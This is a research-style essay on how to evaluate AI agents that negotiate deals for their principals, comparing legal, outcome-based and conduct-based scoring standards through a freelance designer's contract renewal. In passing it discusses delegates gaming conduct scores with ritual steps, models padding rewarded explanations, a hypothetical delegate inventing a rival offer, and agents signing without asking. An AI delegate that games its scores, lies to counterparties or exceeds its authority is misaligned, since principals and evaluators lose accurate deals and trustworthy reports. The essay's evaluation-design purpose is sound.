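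The quick delegate's mistake had an expected cost, even though the other delegate gained nothing by bargaining. Suppose the studio's treatment of other freelancers suggested a 40% chance that a counter-offer would add $2 an hour. Not making one then cost the designer an average of 80 cents an hour, or $800 a year. The studio would have refused, but that doesn't excuse the delegate, which didn't know this when it accepted. The delegate would have a fair defense if it had reason to fear that the studio would withdraw the offer, but the record would have to contain some evidence of that.

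Liu's checks would count both delegates as faithful successes, because neither signed a deal below a limit, exceeded its authority or revealed a secret. Liu records diligence separately, mainly as whether the delegate escalates a complaint when an institution won't change its position.

The two methods catch different faults. If the second delegate had supported its $89 by inventing a rival offer of $95, it would still have matched five of the six steps, but the evaluator would find the lie by comparing the message with the designer's file. Looking only for breaches, however, would miss the laziness.

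### Does a conduct score reward ritual?

Developers who know that an evaluator gives credit for counter-offers and questions can train delegates to make two counter-offers and ask one question in every negotiation. This would raise the score, but it would also interrupt the principal more often and might irritate the counterparty. The objection is serious because developers routinely train models on whatever they can measure.

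This has already happened on a small scale. Huang and colleagues rewarded their models for giving reasons that the evidence supported, and the share of supported reasons rose by up to 49 percentage points. Part of the gain was real, but part came from giving fewer reasons. Scores based on a model's explanation of its own behavior are especially easy to satisfy this way. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which has a judge rate the reasoning that agents state during social games, calls its ratings a proxy because they cover only what the agents express. Cheong and colleagues argue that a model's stated reasoning is not a faithful record of how it reached its answer. An evaluator should therefore score the delegate's actions and messages, and give no credit for a thoughtful explanation.

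One response is to drop credit for process. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which two people with private constraints have to agree on a plan. The benchmark scores only whether the plan is correct. It gives no points for asking questions, because the other person may volunteer the deciding fact, or the agent may already know it. That is sensible where the researchers know which plans are correct, but nobody knows which deals are correct for the designer.

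Trust law had a similar problem. The Maine comments describe how some states used to publish "legal lists" of approved investments, and how long-term bonds, once thought ideal for trusts, turned out to carry serious inflation risk. The prudent investor rule replaced the lists with a test of whether an investment suits the particular trust. Similarly, an evaluator should credit a step only if it made sense in that negotiation. Making a counteroffer is pointless if the studio pays every freelancer from a published scale, and so is asking about a clause that neither draft mentions.

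The evaluator can test whether a delegate is following a script by including negotiations in which the usual steps are wrong. PrincipalBench does this for confidentiality with items in which refusing is the only mistake. For bargaining, some test cases should have a fixed price, or a principal who has already answered the obvious question, to see whether the delegate haggles or asks anyway.

A step should also be part of the reference policy, and earn credit when preferences are unclear, only if it improves results when preferences are known. Where researchers know what the principal wants, they can measure whether delegates that take the step get better deals on average than delegates that skip it. In Liu's benchmark, the rule-based agent that shared evidence and asked before accepting doubtful offers won 0.70 of the possible gain, while agents that only conceded at a steady pace won 0.10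 or less. But diligent steps don't always lead to good deals. In the marketplace results in *SocialReasoning-Bench*, diligent delegates still gave nearly everything to the seller.

Finally, an evaluator can rerun a delegate with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a human negotiator. The evaluator replays the designer's renewal against a simulated studio up to the question about her portfolio, and this time has her answer that she never shows anyone her old work and doesn't mind waiting for payment. Deal A is now worth $12 an hour to her and deal B $6. If the delegate still turns down the $92 and signs for $86, it wasn't using her answer, and it deserves no credit for asking in either run.

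## Decide when the standards disagree

Suppose the designer has thought it over and decided that losing her portfolio rights would cost her $8 an hour and that each extra 30 days' wait for payment would cost her $1. Her delegate has either signed deal A ($92, payment after 60 days, no portfolio rights) without asking her, or signed deal B ($86, other terms unchanged).

| Standard | Deal A | Deal B | Data needed | Who can bend the result | A preference she never stated |
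|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law | Probably a breach | No breach, if the delegate pushed for more and told her about A | What the delegate knew when it signed | The delegate, if its notes record its guesses as her wishes | Counts if a reasonable agent would have inferred it |
| Floor ($3) | Just reaches it | Clears it by $3 | Her likely result alone | The maker, by assuming she would never have asked for a raise | Counts if she would have acted on it |
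| Best achievable outcome ($10) | 0.3 | 0.6 | Her values and the studio's limit | The evaluator, who has to estimate the limit | Counts in full |
| Advocate ($7) | 0% of the way up from the floor | 75% of the way | What an expert would have got | Whoever picks the expert | Counts if an expert would have asked |
| Reflection | She rejects it for B | She chooses it | Her considered answer | Whoever presents the deals | Counts, even if the question created it |
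| Compatible set | Best in 37.5% of the set; maximum regret $9 | Best in 62.5%; maximum regret $6 | Limits on what each term could cost her | The evaluator, who sets the limits | Stays open, as a range |
| Conduct | Misses the portfolio question | Matches 1 step of 3, or 5 of 6, depending on how the delegate bargained | The full log and a reference policy | The developer, by training for the steps | Counts if the delegate should have asked about it |

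On these figures, deal B does better under every standard. But if she doesn't mind losing the rights or waiting for her money, deal A is worth $12 an hour to her, twice as much as B. It is $9 above the floor, scores 0.75 against the best achievable outcome (B scores 0.375), and is the deal she would choose on reflection. Even so, signing A without asking is still probably a breach, the delegate missed a question it should have asked, and A is the best deal in only 37.5% of the compatible set.

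The verdicts that changed depend on what the designer really wants. The others depend on the information the delegate had when it signed, which included nothing about her feelings for her portfolio. An evaluator needs her real wishes to find out how well she did. The delegate's information matters more in deciding whether to trust the delegate with the next freelancer, who may care a great deal about their own portfolio.

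The floor can also conflict with the other standards because it doesn't account for the other deals on offer. Only the conduct standard and agency law's duty of care distinguish a delegate that reached deal B by bargaining from one that accepted it within a minute.

### What each baseline rewards

Developers tend to train delegates on whatever evaluators score, so the choice of baseline also affects how delegates behave. A delegate scored only on obedience can take deal B and stop, or ask permission for everything. One scored against the floor has no reason to keep bargaining once it beats what its principal would have got, and its developer can raise its score most easily by finding timid customers, whose floors are low. Scoring against the best achievable outcome pushes a delegate to sell every right the studio will pay for, unless the evaluator knows what each right is worth to the principal.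 If the test is whether the principal approves on reflection, a delegate may score higher by working on its summary of the deal than by improving the deal.

A delegate judged by the compatible set can gain by never asking its principal anything, so the evaluator has to decide how to treat a gap in the stated preferences that the delegate could have closed.

### Fill the gap or make someone speak

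Courts face a similar decision when a contract leaves something out, and the term the law supplies is called a default rule. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), a fashion designer had given Wood the exclusive right to market her work for a share of the profits, but the contract never said that Wood had to do anything. Judge Benjamin Cardozo inferred from the rest of the deal that Wood had promised to make reasonable efforts.

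One theory is that courts should supply the term most parties would have wanted, which saves people the trouble of writing it down. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that courts should sometimes use a "penalty default" instead. This is a term that at least one party dislikes, chosen so that this party will reveal what it knows in order to get a different one (Boardman 2013, *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*). Their best-known example is an English case of 1854, in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the lost profits because the carrier hadn't known what was at stake. A miller with a lot to lose now has a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more. Scholars still argue over which legal rules, if any, are penalty defaults.

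A majority default would have the designer's delegate keep the portfolio rights, since most freelancers who find clients by showing past work would want that. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested similar guesses in *Generative Gap Filling* by removing a negotiated term from real contracts and asking readers to predict it from the rest. Ordinary people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. A delegate reading a seven-word instruction has much less to go on than a model reading a whole contract, and its guesses will be worst for principals with unusual wishes.

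Schwartz and Scott (2016) object to writing default rules on similar grounds, because the people who draft them lack the local knowledge that good rules need. Some gaps have no majority answer. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, points out that when a contract omits the price, no price is best for both parties, because the price only divides the gains between them. A default can tell the delegate to protect the portfolio, but how much of the studio's money the delegate should give up in the deal has no majority answer either.

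A gap may also exist because people disagreed. Arbel and Hoffman think courts shouldn't guess what the parties wanted when they left a term out to avoid a fight. The designer has nobody to disagree with, but a company's instructions may omit payment terms because its finance and design departments couldn't agree on them, and a delegate that fills this gap takes a side.

An evaluator applying a penalty default to delegates has to decide whom to penalize. It makes more sense to penalize the delegate than the designer, because the delegate has read the draft, including the clause. The designer knows her own wishes best, but treating every term she doesn't mention as worthless to her would make her speak only if she knew the rule and remembered the clause, which a freelancer who has forgotten about her portfolio can't do. When the delegate could have asked and didn't, the evaluator can value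 the missing terms at the worst figures in the compatible set. Deal A, signed without asking, then counts as a loss of $3 an hour instead of an average gain of $4.50. Deal B avoids this penalty because it changes nothing she left unmentioned, but the evaluator can instead deduct the $844 a year that the portfolio question was worth on average.

Without such pressure, agents often proceed despite unclear instructions. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on underspecified tasks, removed or blurred parts of the instructions. When the affected part was a constraint on how to do the job, 77.5% of the runs that finished broke the constraint the user intended. When the affected part was the goal, the figure was 5.6%. The penalty should still apply only to questions whose answers could change the deal, or delegates will ask about everything.

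### When it pays to mislead your own delegate

Both kinds of default rule assume that a principal who speaks tells the truth. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, works out when that is in the principal's interest. A principal describes what they want to an automated proxy, and the proxy turns the description into an action, such as a bid. Some actions are within reach, meaning that some description, true or false, would produce them. The central quantity is

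within-range regret = value of the best action within reach − value of the action that an honest description produces

Both values are measured by the principal's real preferences. Dube proves that this is the most a principal can gain by lying to the proxy. A lie can only make the proxy take an action it would take for some description, so the best lie leads to the best of those actions. Honesty is therefore optimal only when the proxy already takes the best of those actions for an honest principal.

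Suppose a developer worries about freelancers who undervalue their rights, so the delegate averages each designer's stated cost of losing them with a typical figure of $8. Waiting for payment costs this designer nothing, and losing the rights costs her $5. Deal A is worth $7 an hour to her, and deal B is worth $6. If she truthfully says $5, the delegate uses $6.50, values A at $5.50 and signs B. If she says $3, the delegate uses $5.50, values A at $6.50 and signs A. The lie earns her $1 an hour, which is the delegate's within-range regret.

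Dube derives a trilemma for safeguards like this one. A safeguard can't have all three of these properties at once:

- It is binding, meaning that the honest description no longer leads to the best action.
- It is truthful, meaning that no other description does better than the honest one.
- It preserves capability, meaning that some description still leads to the best action.

If the best action is still available but honesty doesn't lead to it, some lie does, which creates an incentive to lie. The averaging rule creates this incentive because it is binding and preserves capability. Banning the sale of portfolio rights would make honesty the best policy again, but it would also prevent every designer from getting deal A. With no safeguard, an honest designer gets deal A, but so does one who has underestimated her portfolio's value.

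Dube tested the effect on 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, each bidding for a client in an auction where the winner pays their own bid. The rival's bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, so the best bid was half of what the item was worth to the client. Most models bid exactly that. Dube then applied a cap that counted only 40% of any amount above 40. If a client truthfully reported a value of 200, the model bid 100, which the cap cut to 64. If the same client claimed a value of about 380, the model bid 190, which the cap cut to 100, the best bid for the client's true value. With all 25 models, clients gained by exaggerating, and the best claim was on average 1.2 to 1.8 times the true value.

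The effect mostly disappeared when the model chose from a short menu of allowed bids, and so knew its options beforehand. Honesty was then best with four of the five models tested. Likewise, a rule against some deals should apply while the delegate is choosing, not change its choice afterwards.

These results come from auctions with a cap that Dube added, and Dube leaves bargaining for later work. A principal also has to know how the delegate responds to mislead it profitably. Someone who negotiates once a year won't know this, but people who use the same delegate often may learn it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, had already shown that users of agents that learn over repeated games generally have an incentive to misreport to them.

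What a principal tells the delegate is evidence of what the principal wants, but it may be slanted, and slanted evidence can shrink the compatible set in the wrong place. An evaluator can look for this problem directly by inventing a principal with known preferences, then giving the delegate an honest brief and several altered ones on that principal's behalf. If an altered brief gets the principal a better deal, the delegate is failing honest users. Dube notes that such a test covers only the version tested, so the evaluator has to repeat it when the model changes.

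### The best result or a sufficient one

A delegate that accepts the first offer to meet its principal's target gives her the same reason to exaggerate. A designer who would be happy with $85 should tell it her target is $88.

Pass marks for results can also cause bad bargaining. Suppose the studio has offered deal B, which is worth $6 an hour to her. The delegate could demand $89 instead. The studio would accept half the time, and otherwise the talks would end and her present terms would continue, so the demand is worth $4.50 an hour on average. If the pass mark is the advocate's $7, signing B always fails and the demand passes half the time, so a delegate trying to pass will gamble, which costs her $1,500 a year on average. If the pass mark is the floor, signing B passes, so the delegate has no reason to try even a risk-free counter-offer. A score that rises with every dollar avoids both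 problems.

Pass marks work better for qualities that stop being more useful past some point. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes that a language model's answers need only reach a threshold on some qualities, such as harmlessness, because answers above it are usually good enough. Keeping a secret and telling the truth are like this, but pay is not, since the designer can use a seventh dollar an hour as well as a sixth. Still, a delegate told to get the best possible result will trade away whatever its score leaves out, so a sufficient rate may be the safer goal when the evaluator knows little about what else the designer values.

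An independent evaluator is the best choice to set whatever thresholds remain, provided that they fix each one before seeing the deal and let the delegate or its maker contest it. The maker has an interest in low thresholds, and the principal usually doesn't know what the studio can pay. Cranefield and Oren (2026) note in *Designing for Accountable Agents* that an agent called to account should be able to point to circumstances outside its control. A delegate that returned with $82 might show, for instance, that the studio pays every freelancer from a fixed scale.

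### A combined procedure

The following procedure is only a suggestion. It comes from none of the works cited, and nobody has tested it.

1. Before looking at the signed deal, write down the compatible set, the floor, the advocate's likely result and the pass marks, with a reason for each.
2. Check the record for breaches of duty. A delegate fails, however good the deal, if it exceeded its authority, served someone else's interests, leaked a secret or lied to either side.
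3. Work out in what share of the compatible set the deal clears the floor. A reasonable pass mark is 90%.
4. Report how far the deal gets from the floor to the advocate's result, as a range across the set.
5. Ask a random sample of principals which of the available deals they would choose on reflection, and compare their answers with the scores.

A breach is a veto because a delegate could otherwise profit from it. If an invented rival offer adds $2 an hour, a modest deduction from the score won't discourage inventing one. Carelessness is a matter of degree, so it should be a veto only in gross cases, such as signing without reading the draft. Otherwise the evaluator records it and uses it to choose between delegates with similar scores.

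Deal A, signed without asking, probably fails the second step. It also fails the third, because it clears the $3 floor in only 62.5% of the set. That share rises to 85% if low values for the portfolio are more common among freelancers, so an evaluator who had set the pass mark at 80% would have to say that the verdict depends on this assumption. Deal B clears the floor throughout the set.

At the fourth step, if the expert could ask the designer about her portfolio, deal B gets between 30% and 75% of the way from the floor to the advocate's result. Deal A ranges from −150% to 90%, where a negative figure means she would have done better alone. Reporting only an average would hide that A might be the better deal or a serious mistake.

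The audit at the fifth step tests the evaluator as much as the delegate. Suppose the evaluator scores 2,000 renewals and asks 100 of the designers to choose among unsigned drafts. If 80 choose the highest-scoring deal, the share who would do so across all 2,000 is probably between 71% and 87%. If most of the other 20 gave up their portfolio rights more readily than the evaluator expected, the limits on the compatible set need changing before the next round.

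### Stakes, reversibility and the ease of asking

The full procedure would be a waste of effort when negotiating over a second-hand bicycle. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists features of a task that should affect how people delegate it, including how serious a failure would be, whether the result is reversible, and how far success is a matter of preference.

| Situation | What changes |
|---|---|
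| A small purchase that the principal can return | Majority defaults fill the gaps, software checks for breaches, and the audit covers very few deals |
| A yearly contract with a principal who answers within a day | The full procedure applies, with a penalty for questions the delegate should have asked |
| A permanent right, or a sum the principal can't afford to lose | The principal compares the drafts before the delegate signs, and the deal must clear the floor in the whole set |
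| A principal whom the delegate can't reach | No penalty for not asking; the delegate should prefer deals that leave unmentioned terms alone |

The delegate shouldn't decide which row applies. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a policy should settle in advance which actions count as high-impact, so that the model doesn't have to guess from the wording of a request. The approval request should name the specific action and its key details, as in "Sign at $92, with payment after 60 days and no right to show this work?", rather than just ask "Shall I go ahead?"

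### What the procedure cannot settle

The veto puts a delegate's trustworthiness ahead of its results, and a principal may disagree with that. If the designer really doesn't care about her portfolio or the wait, the delegate that signed deal A made her $6,000 a year more than deal B would have, and she may find it absurd that it failed. Deal A was worth less than deal B on average across the preferences she might have had, but it was worth more given the ones she has.

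The pass mark at the third step has no correct value either. Someone living from one invoice to the next might want a deal that clears the floor in every case, while someone with savings might be happy with one that does so in 70% of cases.

When a principal can't rank two deals even after thinking about them, the evaluator can only report that neither was a mistake. If a principal forms a preference in response to the evaluator's question, the evaluator can record it but can't tell whether the delegate could have discovered it earlier.

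An evaluator using this procedure also judges everything from the designer's side. The procedure protects the studio from lies but not from a hard bargain, and it gives no weight to others the deal affects, such as a second freelancer who loses hours because the studio spent its budget on the designer's raise.
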